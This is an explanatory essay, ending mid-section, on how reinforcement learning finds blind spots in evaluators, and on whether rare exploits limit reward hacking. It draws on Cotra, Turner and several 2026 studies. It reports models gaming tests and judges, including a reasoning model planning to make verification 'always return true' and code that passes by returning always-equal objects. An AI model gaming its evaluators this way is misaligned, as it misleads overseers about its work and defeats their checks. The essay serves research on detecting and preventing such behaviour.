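# Exploration as the limit on how fast reinforcement learning finds an evaluator's blind spots

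## How reinforcement learning can teach a model to game its evaluator

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its behaviour and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it after first training the model to predict text, and it is a large part of how a text predictor becomes an assistant, a programmer or a solver of mathematics problems. The score comes from an evaluator, such as a person rating answers or a program running tests. Evaluators make mistakes, so the score rarely measures exactly what the developers want. When a model learns to earn its score through those mistakes instead of by doing the task, researchers call this reward hacking, or gaming the evaluator.

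The problem is older than language models. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) describes a simulated boat that circled to collect bonus items instead of finishing its race, and a robot claw that fooled a human observer by hovering in front of the ball it was supposed to grab. Rogero also cites a more recent finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of one benchmark. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts such cases into two overlapping groups. In the first, the scoring rule is flawed, so behaviour that is valid under the rule misses the goal. In the second, the rule is reasonable, but a bug or omission in the environment lets the system bypass the challenge.

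Under a formal definition that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits to Skalse and colleagues, a reward function is hackable when optimising it can decrease the true reward. A flawed evaluator makes reward hacking possible, but training strengthens only behaviour that the model has produced, so the model must first happen to produce behaviour that exploits the flaw. Trying out different behaviours is called exploration, and how much it limits the gaming of evaluators depends on the mechanics of training.

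### One training step

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model's policy is the resulting distribution over responses to a prompt, and a rollout is a single response drawn from it during training. Any one long response has a tiny probability, so it is more useful to consider the probability of a class of responses, such as all summaries that contain an invented citation.

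*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training as generating responses, assigning them rewards and updating the model to favour those with higher rewards. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) gives a small but typical example. At each step, the trainer samples eight rollouts for each of 32 mathematics problems, 256 in all, and a second language model accepts or rejects each answer.

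The trainer then uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to compare each rollout with the others for the same problem. GRPO calculates a rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the rollout's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the judge accepts one answer out of eight, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.5 and the other seven get about −0.35 each. If it accepts six, each accepted answer gets only about 0.5. If all eight receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem at that step.

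Finally, the trainer updates the model's weights slightly, so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. It then samples again from the changed policy. Lyu and colleagues repeated this for 300 steps, for a total of 76,800 rollouts in one training run.

*Sparsity Curse* (2026) sets out the standard objective, which is the average reward over every output the policy might write, weighted by each output's probability. These outputs include even the best possible exploit of the evaluator, but nobody can compute the average exactly, so the trainer estimates it from sampled rollouts. An output that was never sampled adds nothing to the estimate, however highly the evaluator would have scored it.

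The probability of an output that was never sampled may still change, because all outputs depend on the same weights and training on one response can make similar responses more likely. But this change comes from the scores that other outputs received, so it doesn't reflect how the evaluator would have scored the unsampled one.

### What evaluators miss

Four kinds of evaluator supply the scores. The most direct is a human rater, who grades answers or picks the better of two. People are too slow to score every rollout, so developers usually train a reward model, a second network that learns to predict human ratings. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, said in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours that people look at a small fraction of the outputs, while the reward model scores every one. When no fixed rule can check an answer, a language model can act as judge, often by comparing the answer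 with a reference solution. The fourth kind is an automatic test, such as a program that compares a final number with the known answer or runs code to see whether it works.

Judges, automatic tests and reward models all have blind spots, meaning kinds of bad output that they accept. An exploit is an output that earns reward through a blind spot. One of the judges that Lyu and colleagues audited accepted a lone "{" as a correct answer to 63% of mathematics problems. Automatic tests check only a fixed set of cases, so a program can pass by storing the expected results. Reward models can learn to reward features that nobody intended. Rogero recounts that a reward model OpenAI built to give its models a "Nerdy" persona scored answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Several versions of ChatGPT then mentioned goblins far too often.

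Suppose a company trains a model to summarise documents, with a citation after each claim, and pays people to rate the summaries. The raters like citations but do not open them. The blind spot is the unsupported citation, and the exploit is a summary that looks well sourced but cites references that do not support its claims.

Some real raters behave roughly like this. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gathered more than 12,000 votes from users who compared pairs of answers from models with web search. Users tended to prefer the answer with more citations. For about 800 conversations, the researchers also used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. Users' preferences were positively associated with supporting citations (a coefficient of 0.285) and almost as strongly with irrelevant ones (0.273). These are correlations, and the researchers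 call for controlled experiments to establish the cause.

Other raters are more careful. On *SciArena* (2025), a platform for questions about scientific literature, users clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges in two datasets preferred fewer citations in total, and that judges in one of those datasets marked down answers whose inline citations did not match the reference list. Blind spots therefore vary with the evaluator and the kind of task, and a developer cannot assume that one group of raters shares another's.

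Lyu and colleagues define exposure as propensity multiplied by acceptance rate. Propensity is the probability that the policy produces the exploit when the trainer samples from it normally, and the acceptance rate is the share of cases in which the evaluator wrongly rewards the exploit. Suppose the summariser invents a supporting reference once in 10,000 summaries, and the raters accept nine in ten of these. At 256 rollouts a step, such a summary appears about once every 39 steps, or roughly eight times in a 300-step run, and about seven of those earn a reward.

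At first nobody would notice the exploit. But each reward makes it slightly more common, so the next instance tends to come sooner and is rewarded in turn. An exploit's onset is the training step at which its frequency passes a stated threshold. Lyu and colleagues place it where the exploit's share of test answers has risen at least five percentage points above its starting level and is still that high at the next check. Other researchers use different thresholds, so a reported onset is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

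### The argument that ability is enough

Cotra pays little attention to propensity in an influential argument from the 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. The essay considers a training method that Cotra calls human feedback on diverse tasks. An imaginary company first trains a model to predict text and other data and to imitate people using a computer. It then trains the model with reinforcement learning on a wide range of work, from programming to business advice, with human judgement as a central source of reward. The company is in a hurry and takes only the obvious safety measures.

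Cotra assumes that the finished model can do scientific research on its own, and infers that it would also understand how its own training works, including the psychology of the people who rate it. She compares the model to a student who knows exactly how a professor's politics affect essay grades.

Raters are sometimes wrong. A rater who holds a false belief will mark down the true answer, and others respond to charm or overlook harms that are slow or spread thinly over many people. In these cases an answer aimed at the rater's approval scores higher than an honest one, and when the rater is right the two score the same. Over the whole of training, a policy of seeking approval therefore scores higher than a policy of honesty. Cotra calls the approval-seeking policy "playing the training game". Honesty could score as well only if the training data contained no situation in which the model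 could detect that dishonesty would score higher.

On this view, better raters do not remove the problem. Hiring more thoughtful people, or asking the model to justify its answers, changes which errors are worth exploiting, but some errors remain. In Cotra's argument, honest effort may be a model's best route to a high score while it understands its raters poorly. Once it can predict them, feedback rewards what they will approve instead of what is good, and so stops working as a guide. Cotra suggests that a model with enough knowledge from its earlier training might start trying to maximise reward "nearly immediately" when reinforcement learning begins. The essay also argues that the result could be a takeover by AI systems, but the claim about feedback does not depend on that.

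In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra described two intuitions about how often raters would have to make mistakes for a model to learn to exploit them. Some people think even one mistake in 10,000 is enough, because a model that exploits it will outscore one that does not. Others think training can tolerate more mistakes. They compare it to raising a child who sometimes gets away with things but is usually caught while young, and who grows up with a general sense that deceit does not work. Cotra knew of little experimental work that could settle the disagreement.

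Both intuitions are about how rarely the evaluator errs, and leave out how rarely the model produces an output the evaluator would misjudge. Cotra noticed this gap, and explained in a footnote to the essay that "incentivized" means only that playing the training game would receive more reward than the alternatives. Cotra treated whether training would find that behaviour as a separate question, but believed it would. Cotra argued that to expect otherwise is to bet that the training process is powerful enough to produce a transformative model and yet fails in just the way that suits its developers.

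### The reply from exploration

The reply is that this bet may be reasonable, because a reward cannot affect training until the model receives it. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* contains an early version of this argument. Some classical theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will end up with the policy that earns the most reward. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps a table with an estimated value for every possible situation and repeatedly passes the value of distant rewards back to the situations that lead to them. If the largest reward in the world came from a drug on another continent, the finished policy would travel there. Turner objects that no practical system tries everything ("Your learning algorithm doesn't force you to try drugs"), so real systems do not meet the conditions of these theorems.

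Turner's target, which differs somewhat from Cotra's, is the claim that trained systems will come to value reward for its own sake. A summariser can pad its citations without valuing reward in that way, but Turner's point about exploration still applies to it in full.

Suppose a model would correctly answer, if asked, that its raters never open the links in its summaries. Suppose also that it has learned from ordinary text to cite what it has read, and that all 256 rollouts in a training step do so. The trainer then compares honest summaries with each other and reinforces the better ones. The update would be identical if the raters opened every link but had otherwise the same opinions, so neither the blind spot nor the model's knowledge of it affects that step. Even if the model can predict that an exploit would work, training can't reinforce the exploit until the model samples it.

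This can be a serious obstacle when the exploit is rare. With a propensity of one in a million, the exploit has about a 93% chance of never appearing in a run of 76,800 rollouts. Training also rewards honest summaries at every step, which may make the exploit even rarer. The first attempt may be clumsy too, and if a rater catches it, the rollout gets a negative advantage and training makes the exploit less likely. Lyu and colleagues observed the effect of a low propensity when they trained an unmodified model against a judge with known flaws. The model produced only five outputs of the relevant kinds in 76,800, and exploitation never set in.

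The reply grants that the evaluator is flawed and that the exploit would earn a high reward. It disputes only when, or whether, training finds the exploit. A run with a hundred million rollouts would turn up that one-in-a-million exploit about a hundred times. Cotra also points out that a successful attempt to bypass the raters would reinforce itself, even if the model made it only as an exploratory action. Turner had not yet analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has been trained on a great deal of text about cheating, graders and tests, and may from the start try some exploits much more often than once in a million rollouts.

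Reasoning models may also find exploits by working them out, without having to sample them by luck. These language models are trained to write out a chain of thought before they answer, and in it they can consider what their evaluator checks. Rogero quotes an OpenAI model that wrote, during training, "We can circumvent verify to always return true."

How long does a model have to search for an exploit before it starts to game its evaluator? Does it still have to search if it reasons before it answers?

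## Why knowing an evaluator's errors is not the same as exploiting them

If the summariser can write a summary with a realistic invented reference when asked, it has the ability to produce the exploit. If, when shown that summary and asked whether its raters would notice, it correctly answers that they would not because they never open the links, it has knowledge of the blind spot. Neither test measures its propensity to invent references in training, where the prompt contains only a document and a request to summarise it. Of the three, only propensity counts towards exposure.

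A model can know about an evaluator's error, be able to exploit it, or tend to exploit it, and it can have one of these without the others. It may understand that a set of tests would accept a program that tampers with the test inputs, yet be unable to write such a program. It may also write in a style that its judge favours without knowing this. The exploration argument is mainly about a model that has both the ability and the knowledge but almost never produces the exploit. People are often in this position, such as an employee who knows which expenses the auditor never checks but goes years without padding a claim.

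It is fairly easy to measure a model's ability to exploit an evaluator's errors by asking it to do so, and its propensity by sampling responses to ordinary prompts and counting the exploits. Its knowledge of the errors is harder to measure, because asking what the raters overlook already suggests that they overlook something. A correct answer may therefore show only that the model can recognise a blind spot when prompted to look for one.

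### What a reward strengthens

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner explains why knowing about an evaluator might not change a model's behaviour. Turner argues that a reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, making them more likely in similar situations, but does not automatically create thoughts about reward. The paper suggests the term "cognition-updater" instead, because "reward" sounds like something the system must want.

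Turner's example is an AI that learns to tidy up. A person presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, and each press strengthens habits such as spotting litter and picking it up. Later the AI correctly works out that pressing the button changes its behaviour, and considers pressing it. Turner sees no reason it would. No earlier reward followed a thought about the button, so training has given the AI no tendency to act on what it understands about its evaluator.

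An AI might still press the button by accident while exploring, so Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the AI can foresee what pressing it would do. This advice is hard to apply to a summariser, because everything it writes in training goes to the flawed evaluator.

Turner also considers the objection that training selects for high reward and so must favour models that aim at reward. Turner replies that training selects equally for whatever always accompanies reward. If a system earns a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours heading for red objects as strongly as it favours aiming at reward.

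But reward does not always match task completion when the evaluator makes mistakes. In the comments under the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to do better by choosing the actions it expects to earn reward than by trying to complete the task. Christiano therefore expected training to move towards reward-seeking over time. Incomplete exploration could prevent this only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which Christiano called an extremely strong condition.

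Steve Byrnes, another researcher, replied that reward and task completion may coincide in the first examples a system sees, and that the system could come to care about either. An agent might also deliberately avoid exploring if it foresaw that new rewards would change what it cares about. Richard Ngo added that this need not be deliberate, because a system that has explored only some of its options may settle on other goals before training converges. Lukas Finnveden found Byrnes's account plausible if reward departs from the task only in extreme cases, such as an AI seizing control of its own reward, but less plausible if small departures are everywhere. For instance, a model trained on human feedback might almost always earn slightly more reward by predicting which action the human will rate highest.

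Finnveden's distinction is probably the most useful one for real evaluators. If raters slightly prefer long or flattering answers, exploration limits very little, because the policy's ordinary rollouts already vary in length and flattery and training can reinforce the difference from the first step. But if the policy never invents references, training can't reinforce inventing them. A commenter on a follow-up post noted that training reinforces only the shortcuts a policy actually takes, and compared this to a computer program with several branches. When a trainer calculates how to adjust such a program, the calculation depends only on the branch that ran, not on what the other branches would have returned.

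Whether this reasoning applies depends on the learning algorithm. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from the rewards it received. GRPO is one of these methods. A model-based method also learns to predict the results of actions, so it can choose an action for its predicted reward before any such action has earned one. A 2024 forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, recounts that the pseudonymous writer Gwern disagreed with Turner, arguing that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of algorithms.

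Language models complicate this division. GRPO is model-free, but the language model it trains has learned from text by people who predict rewards and plan for them, and may imitate that planning. Some models act on an evaluator's bias after only reading a description of it, without being rewarded for doing so. Turner wrote in late 2025 that the original essay had missed how much these models know about reward when reinforcement learning begins. The models may therefore already have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. Turner still thinks that systems trained this way won't primarily pursue the reward signal itself, and treats finding unintended solutions as a separate matter.

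So a model that knows an evaluator's errors may or may not exploit them, and the argument alone is not enough to determine how far a particular model will exploit the errors it knows about.

### Exploits that models find only when asked

*Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, provides the most direct comparison of ability with propensity. It describes about 750 programming problems, with 26 types of exploit. For each type, EleutherAI wrote a separate flawed verifier, a program that scores the submitted code and can be fooled in one particular way. A secure verifier scores the same code properly, and the difference between the two scores indicates how much a model gains from the flaw.

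The exploits vary in difficulty. One of the easiest is inserting a particular string as a comment. In one of the harder ones, the verifier computes the expected results from the same inputs it passes to the submitted code, so the code can change those inputs to a case with a known answer. The problem descriptions contain hints, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages, from which a model could in principle deduce the flaw.

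EleutherAI first tried reinforcement learning, mainly on the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3. The researchers tested single attempts, repeated attempts with feedback, different mixtures of exploits and different training settings. The models learned to exploit the verifiers very slowly, if at all. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure scores grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Even this gap overstates the amount of exploitation, because much of it came from genuine but buggy attempts that passed an incomplete set of tests.

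The exception was when the researchers explicitly told the models to look for exploits, which EleutherAI considered too unlike normal training to use in its study. The instruction changed what the models sampled, though the verifiers were no easier to fool. Once exploits appeared among the rollouts, training could reinforce them. However, the models also learned from the instruction that exploits existed and were welcome, so it may have increased their knowledge of exploits as well as their propensity to use them.

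In a second experiment, EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 371 worked examples covering 13 types of exploit, instead of using reinforcement learning. It then tested the models on 13 other types, with and without an instruction to look for exploits. With the instruction, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new exploits. Without it, GPT-OSS exploited the verifier in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in under 5%.

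The two models therefore had about the same ability, as far as this test could measure it, but one had at least five times the other's propensity to exploit the verifier. Fine-tuning mostly made them more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked, although a few exploits became possible only afterwards. The test did not measure knowledge separately. A model that found an exploit on request had presumably worked out what the verifier would accept, but it had been told to look for one.

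EleutherAI speculates that Qwen models learned so slowly in the first experiment because they rarely use exploits unless asked. This is plausible, but the two experiments used Qwen models of different sizes, and EleutherAI had not yet trained GPT-OSS in the same way to see whether it would learn faster. A rate just under 5% would also supply about a dozen attempts in each step of 256 rollouts, which should be plenty if the verifier accepts them. The models in the first experiment, which had seen no examples, probably started at a much lower rate or produced only a few of the easier exploits. EleutherAI chose GPT-OSS for its further work, and one of its later studies uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of rare outputs.

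### Features that a model can easily produce

Programming exploits take some skill, so part of the delay could come from models trying and failing. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, largely removed this difficulty. They built a training environment called CHERRL, in which the evaluator's blind spot is a preference that they added themselves. A language model first judges each answer against a list of criteria and gives a clean score. A second judge checks whether the answer contains a favoured feature. The score used in training is

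training score = clean score + α × b

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and α sets the size of the bonus. In the main experiments α was 0.5.

The researchers tested four features: particular words, such as "empower"; a tone of blessing or reassurance; praise of the answer within the answer itself; and a fixed format, such as a three-part structure. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on two tasks, following detailed instructions (the VerInstruct dataset) and answering health questions (HealthBench). Testing each feature on both tasks gave eight settings.

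They also tested directly whether the model could produce each feature by putting the requirement in the prompt. In 300 trials per feature, the model used the favoured words every time and the format 66% of the time. During training it had no such instruction and had to find the bonus through its own rollouts.

Wang and colleagues defined onset as the step at which the average bonus had reached a set level and the feature appeared in a set share of the highest-scoring answers. Because any single cut-off would be arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations of the two thresholds, with shares from 15% to 30%, and used the step that came up most often.

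| Task and favoured feature | Onset (training step) | Odds ratio with task success | Success when told to use the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 1.02 | 99% |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 100% |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 100% |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 0.86 | 66% |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 95% |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 95% |
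| VerInstruct, tone | none | not given | 99% |
| HealthBench, format | none | not given | 66% |

The model could praise its own answer on request 95% of the time, and the judge rewarded self-praise from the first step, but the habit took more than 450 steps to take hold. With the same size of bonus, the tone feature took hold by step 68 on health questions, where answers often end with a reassuring phrase, but never did on instruction following. Wang and colleagues suggest that features failed to take hold in two settings because they are rare in those tasks, and that they might have done so with much longer training.

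They explain the other differences with an odds ratio, calculated over the first 60 steps, before any exploit had taken hold. The ratio is the odds that a successful answer (one with a clean score above 0.5) contains the feature, divided by the odds that a failed answer does. If 20 of 100 successful answers contain self-praise, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 30 of 90 failed answers contain it, the odds are 30 to 60, or 0.5. The odds ratio is then 0.25 divided by 0.5, or 0.5. A ratio above 1 means the feature tends to accompany success, and a ratio below 1 means it tends to accompany failure.

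Training on the real task alone may spread the feature when the ratio is high, because good answers happen to contain it. When the ratio is low, answers with the feature tend to have lower clean scores, which offsets part of the bonus. Across the six settings with an onset, low ratios went with late onsets, as the table shows.

The relationship is looser than Wang and colleagues suggest, though. They repeated two of the settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, and calculated the odds ratio over the first 30 steps as well as the first 60. This gives six comparisons between the format feature on VerInstruct and the favoured words on HealthBench. The format feature had the higher ratio in five of the six, which should have meant an earlier onset, but its onset came more than 180 steps later at every bonus size. An odds ratio also doesn't measure how common a feature is, since it can be 1 whether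 a phrase appears in half of all answers or in one in a thousand.

A larger bonus brought onset forward, but not in proportion to its size. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset for the favoured words on HealthBench from step 133 to step 70, but the onset for the format feature only from step 316 to step 262. This may be partly because GRPO divides by the spread of scores within each group, so tripling the bonus does not triple the advantage.

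The model's ability to produce a feature seems to have mattered more after onset. The format feature, which was hardest for the model to produce, took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, whatever the bonus. The favoured words on HealthBench rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps with the standard bonus.

CHERRL is good evidence that ability is not enough for a model to exploit an evaluator's errors quickly, since the model could already produce features that training took hundreds of steps to establish. It is weaker evidence that knowledge is not enough, because the set-up gave the model no information about what the second judge rewarded, and the researchers did not test whether the model worked this out. A model that knew about the bonus in advance might have used it at once.

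### Knowledge that grows during training

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) repeatedly questioned a programming model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, during training to find out what it understood about its evaluator. They use the title, shortened to PRIME, as the name for a combined ability to judge whether a solution is correct, predict whether the evaluator will accept it, and identify how a wrong solution could pass.

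The researchers trained the model with GRPO on competition problems. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test suite with three known weaknesses. One weakness lets a program pass every comparison with the right answer by returning an object that evaluates as equal to anything. The model saw only the problem statements, with no description of the tests or their weaknesses. The researchers used a complete test suite, which did not affect the reward, to check whether the programs worked. They counted a program as an exploit if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete suite and under 10% on the complete one.

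At each checkpoint, the model received the same set of problems with finished solutions and was asked whether each solution solved the problem, whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and whether there was a concrete way it could pass despite failing the task. Two other language models graded the replies from 0 to 5.

The answers improved in a consistent order. Scores passed the researchers' threshold at about step 27 for judging correctness, step 47 for predicting the evaluator, and step 103 for explaining the exploit. Frequent exploitation, defined as at least 25% of programs in two consecutive evaluations, began at about step 164. The exact length of these leads depends on the thresholds, because explanation grades and exploit frequency are on different scales. Still, for a period the model could often explain how an exploit worked but did not yet use exploits often.

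The model's understanding, as measured by these scores, also helped predict how often it would exploit the evaluator soon afterwards, beyond what its current exploit rate predicted. Beigi and colleagues sorted 200 checkpoints from before the onset by their current exploit rate and by their score, the share of exploits on which the model answered all three questions well. Checkpoints with an exploit rate below 5% but a high score averaged a rate of 37% twenty steps later, while those with a rate of 15% to 30% but a low score averaged 25%.

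An experiment on the model's internal activity also suggests that this knowledge contributes to the exploits. The researchers identified patterns of activity associated with good answers to each question and removed them while the model wrote programs. The exploit rate fell by 26 percentage points, and accuracy on a separate coding test hardly changed (0.61 before, 0.59 after). However, the model also failed more problems without exploiting the evaluator, so the removal affected more than cheating.

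One objection to using these results in the dispute over exploration is that Cotra's argument concerns a model that understands its evaluator before reinforcement learning starts, while Beigi and colleagues mostly measured understanding that grew during training. If training teaches the model about the evaluator, exploitation could lag behind understanding simply because the model learns the two at different speeds from the same rewards.

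Some evidence supports this objection. In an example that the researchers trace through training, the model used the always-equal object by step 40, long before its explanations of exploits passed the threshold. At that point, its reasoning presented the trick as a proper solution. By step 140, it stated that the program did not solve the problem but that the tests would accept it anyway. The model's reasoning about a fixed set of exploits changed in the same way. It defended 82% of them as correct at step 40, but only 14% by step 200. The model seems to have sampled an exploit first and understood it later. That fits the view that exploits must appear before training can reinforce them, but it is not an example of a model that knew about an error and left it alone.

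The researchers give a baseline of about 0.15 for honest models on their combined measure, so such a model answers all three questions well for roughly 15% of the exploits it is shown. Some knowledge of the exploits therefore did not depend on training with flawed tests. But it is much easier for a model to recognise an exploit it has been shown, when asked how it might pass, than to think of it while solving a problem.

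A model can also know more about an evaluator's errors than other models do without exploiting them more. By the end of training with the flawed tests, the untuned version of Llama 3 8B scored 0.65 on the combined measure, and the instruction-tuned version scored 0.82, the highest of any model tested. Yet the instruction-tuned version's exploit rate was 48%, within the 45% to 50% range of the untuned models of similar size. Beigi and colleagues suggest that safety training partly suppressed the exploits. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 0.10 and used exploits 8% of the time, perhaps because it lacked the understanding, the programming skill, or both.

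The best test of the objection starts with a model that has already learned the evaluator's errors. At about step 180, when 40% of the model's programs were exploits, the researchers copied it and continued training the copy on the complete tests. The copy's exploit rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later reached 3%. Its combined measure of knowledge stayed at about 0.73, and it could still explain how most of the exploits worked even though it had nearly stopped using them.

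After 80 steps of this honest training, the researchers switched the reward back to the flawed tests without telling the model. The model knew about the exploits from the start of this second phase, as in Cotra's argument. Exploitation became frequent again after 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Knowledge alone had not kept the model using the exploits while they earned no reward, but it returned to them quickly once they earned reward again.

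The model's knowledge could explain its faster return, but so could the propensity of about 3% that it kept. In groups of eight rollouts, that propensity would put at least one exploit in about a fifth of the groups from the first step after the switch. A model with the same propensity and no understanding of the tests might have returned just as fast. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a model that understands the weaknesses in its tests but has never practised exploiting them.

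## How long it takes to find and reinforce a rare exploit

The model that Beigi and colleagues switched back to flawed tests still had a propensity of about 3%, but many exploits start at far lower rates. Such an exploit becomes common in two phases. The search phase lasts until a rollout contains the exploit and earns a reward. In the growth phase, repeated rewards make the exploit common.

### Waiting for the first reward

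Suppose the trainer draws N rollouts per step, the policy's propensity for the exploit is p, and the evaluator accepts the exploit at rate f. Each step then yields Npf rewarded exploits on average, so the average wait for the first one is about

1 / (N × p × f) steps

With 256 rollouts per step and an acceptance rate of 0.6, the first rewarded exploit takes an average of about 65 steps to appear if the propensity is one in 10,000, and about 6,500 steps if it is one in a million. The chance that a 300-step run has no rewarded exploits is about 1% at the higher propensity and 95% at the lower one.

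How many steps a run takes to first reward the exploit depends heavily on luck. When the exploit occurs at a rate of one in 10,000, about one run in ten rewards it within seven steps, and one in twenty takes more than 195. Two runs with identical settings can therefore first reward it well over 100 steps apart.

The three factors are interchangeable, so drawing 100 times as many rollouts per step would cut the 6,500 steps to 65. Whether a propensity counts as low therefore depends on how many rollouts a developer can run.

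The formula assumes that the propensity stays constant during the search, although training on ordinary answers may raise or lower it. It also uses an average over prompts. A summariser that invents references once in 10,000 summaries might do so once in 100 on obscure medical topics and never elsewhere. The average wait is the same as if the invented references were spread evenly across topics, but the exploit can grow much faster on the prompts where it is fairly common.

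### What one reward is worth

Under GRPO, the value of a reward depends on how the rest of the group did. For groups of eight in which the evaluator either accepts or rejects each answer, Lyu and colleagues give the advantage of an accepted answer as

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

where q is the share of the group that the evaluator accepts. The advantage falls from about 2.47 for a lone accepted answer to about 0.94 when the evaluator accepts four of the eight, and to zero when it accepts all of them.

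Training therefore reinforces an exploit most strongly on problems where honest attempts fail. In the first ten training steps, the more vulnerable judges in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. An accepted answer received an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on the hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on the easy ones.

The search formula doesn't account for exploits that the evaluator rejects, which training usually discourages. On average, sampling an exploit makes it more common only if the evaluator accepts it more often than the other answers in its group. An exploit accepted 30% of the time will tend to become less common if ordinary answers are accepted 50% of the time.

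Group size also matters. A group of 64 is more likely than a smaller one to contain a rare exploit, and a lone accepted answer in it would get an advantage of about 7.9. *SimHack* (2026), which analyses 325 training runs on programming tasks, found that more rollouts per prompt made reward hacking start earlier, and that the model's starting propensity to hack did not alone determine when it began.

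### Two laws of growth

The simplest model of growth is a policy with only two possible outputs, the exploit and an ordinary answer. A single number z, called a logit, sets the propensity through the softmax function that language models use to turn scores into probabilities:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A small increase in z raises p by p(1 − p) times as much. If the exploit earns Δ more reward on average than the ordinary answer, the policy's average reward rises with z at the rate Δp(1 − p). The plain policy gradient moves z in proportion to that slope, at a learning rate η. Multiplying by p(1 − p) again converts the movement of z into movement of p:

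dp/dt = ηΔ p²(1 − p)²

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives an equation of this form for the share of wrong answers under GRPO. When p is small, it grows slowly for two reasons. The exploit appears in few rollouts, so it is rarely rewarded, and each update to the logit barely changes a probability close to zero.

If the starting propensity p is small, the time the exploit takes to become common is about 1/(ηΔp). The propensity takes half of that time to double once and another quarter to double again. On a chart, the exploit therefore seems absent for most of the run and then takes over abruptly, even though the training rule never changes.

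Logistic growth lacks one of the two factors:

dp/dt = ηΔ p(1 − p)

Every doubling now takes about the same time while p is small, so the total time depends on the logarithm of 1/p. Biologists use the same equation, a case of replicator dynamics, to describe how a favourable variant spreads through a population. In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) compared it with the softmax policy gradient and found that unlikely actions recover slowly under the policy gradient because of its extra factor of p. In their example, a player learns to match an opponent's coin, and the opponent switches from heads to tails after 40% of the rounds. By then the learner rarely plays tails, so it adapts slowly. If an evaluator develops a blind spot late in training, the policy might be slow to exploit it for the same reason.

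Rad and colleagues obtain logistic growth when the size of an update is measured by the change in the policy's probabilities instead of its logits. They also derive an intermediate case for GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation. This is small when successes are rare, so a rare success counts for more. If the evaluator accepts every exploit and nothing else, the growth rate becomes η[p(1 − p)]^1.5.

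| Growth law | Time to reach 50% from one in 10,000 | Time to reach 50% from one in a million | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | about 10,000 | about 1,000,000 | 100 |
| GRPO with very large groups | about 200 | about 2,000 | 10 |
| Logistic | 9.2 | 13.8 | 1.5 |

The times are in units of 1/(ηΔ), not training steps, with Δ equal to 1 for GRPO. Because η means something different in each law, the ratios are more informative than the times.

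The GRPO row overstates how fast very rare exploits grow when groups are small. At a propensity of one in 10,000, the formula gives each success an advantage of about 100, but the maximum in a group of eight is 2.47. With that limit, the propensity p of a very rare exploit grows at a rate proportional to p², as it does under the plain gradient. Lyu and colleagues measured onset times that were roughly inversely proportional to exposure, which also fits the plain gradient better than logistic growth.

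All three laws describe an average over infinitely many rollouts. Rad and colleagues compare the effect of finite sampling to genetic drift, the random change in a small population's genes. An exploit that should grow on average may still disappear for a while because an unusually strict judge scored the few rollouts that contained it.

### Why a language model does not follow these laws exactly

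A language model has no separate logit for each exploit, because all its outputs depend on the same weights. If raters reward a summary with an invented medical reference, the model may become more likely to invent legal references too. The two-outcome model leaves out this effect, which speeds up the exploit's growth across prompts.

Because behaviors share weights, training on other behaviors can also change an exploit's probability before the exploit has ever been rewarded. Rewarding summaries for having more citations might make invented citations more likely, while rewarding accurate quotation might make them less likely. The effect of a given change to the weights also varies during training, whereas in the two-outcome model the effect of a given change to the logit depends only on p. The equations can therefore show why rare exploits may stay hidden for a long time, but they can't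 predict the training step at which one will appear.

### How a penalty can cap an exploit

Many trainers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It takes the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become, and averages this over the outputs of the new policy. The trainer then maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence

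where β sets the price of drifting. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the penalty as a payment for raising the probability of responses that the starting model considered unlikely.

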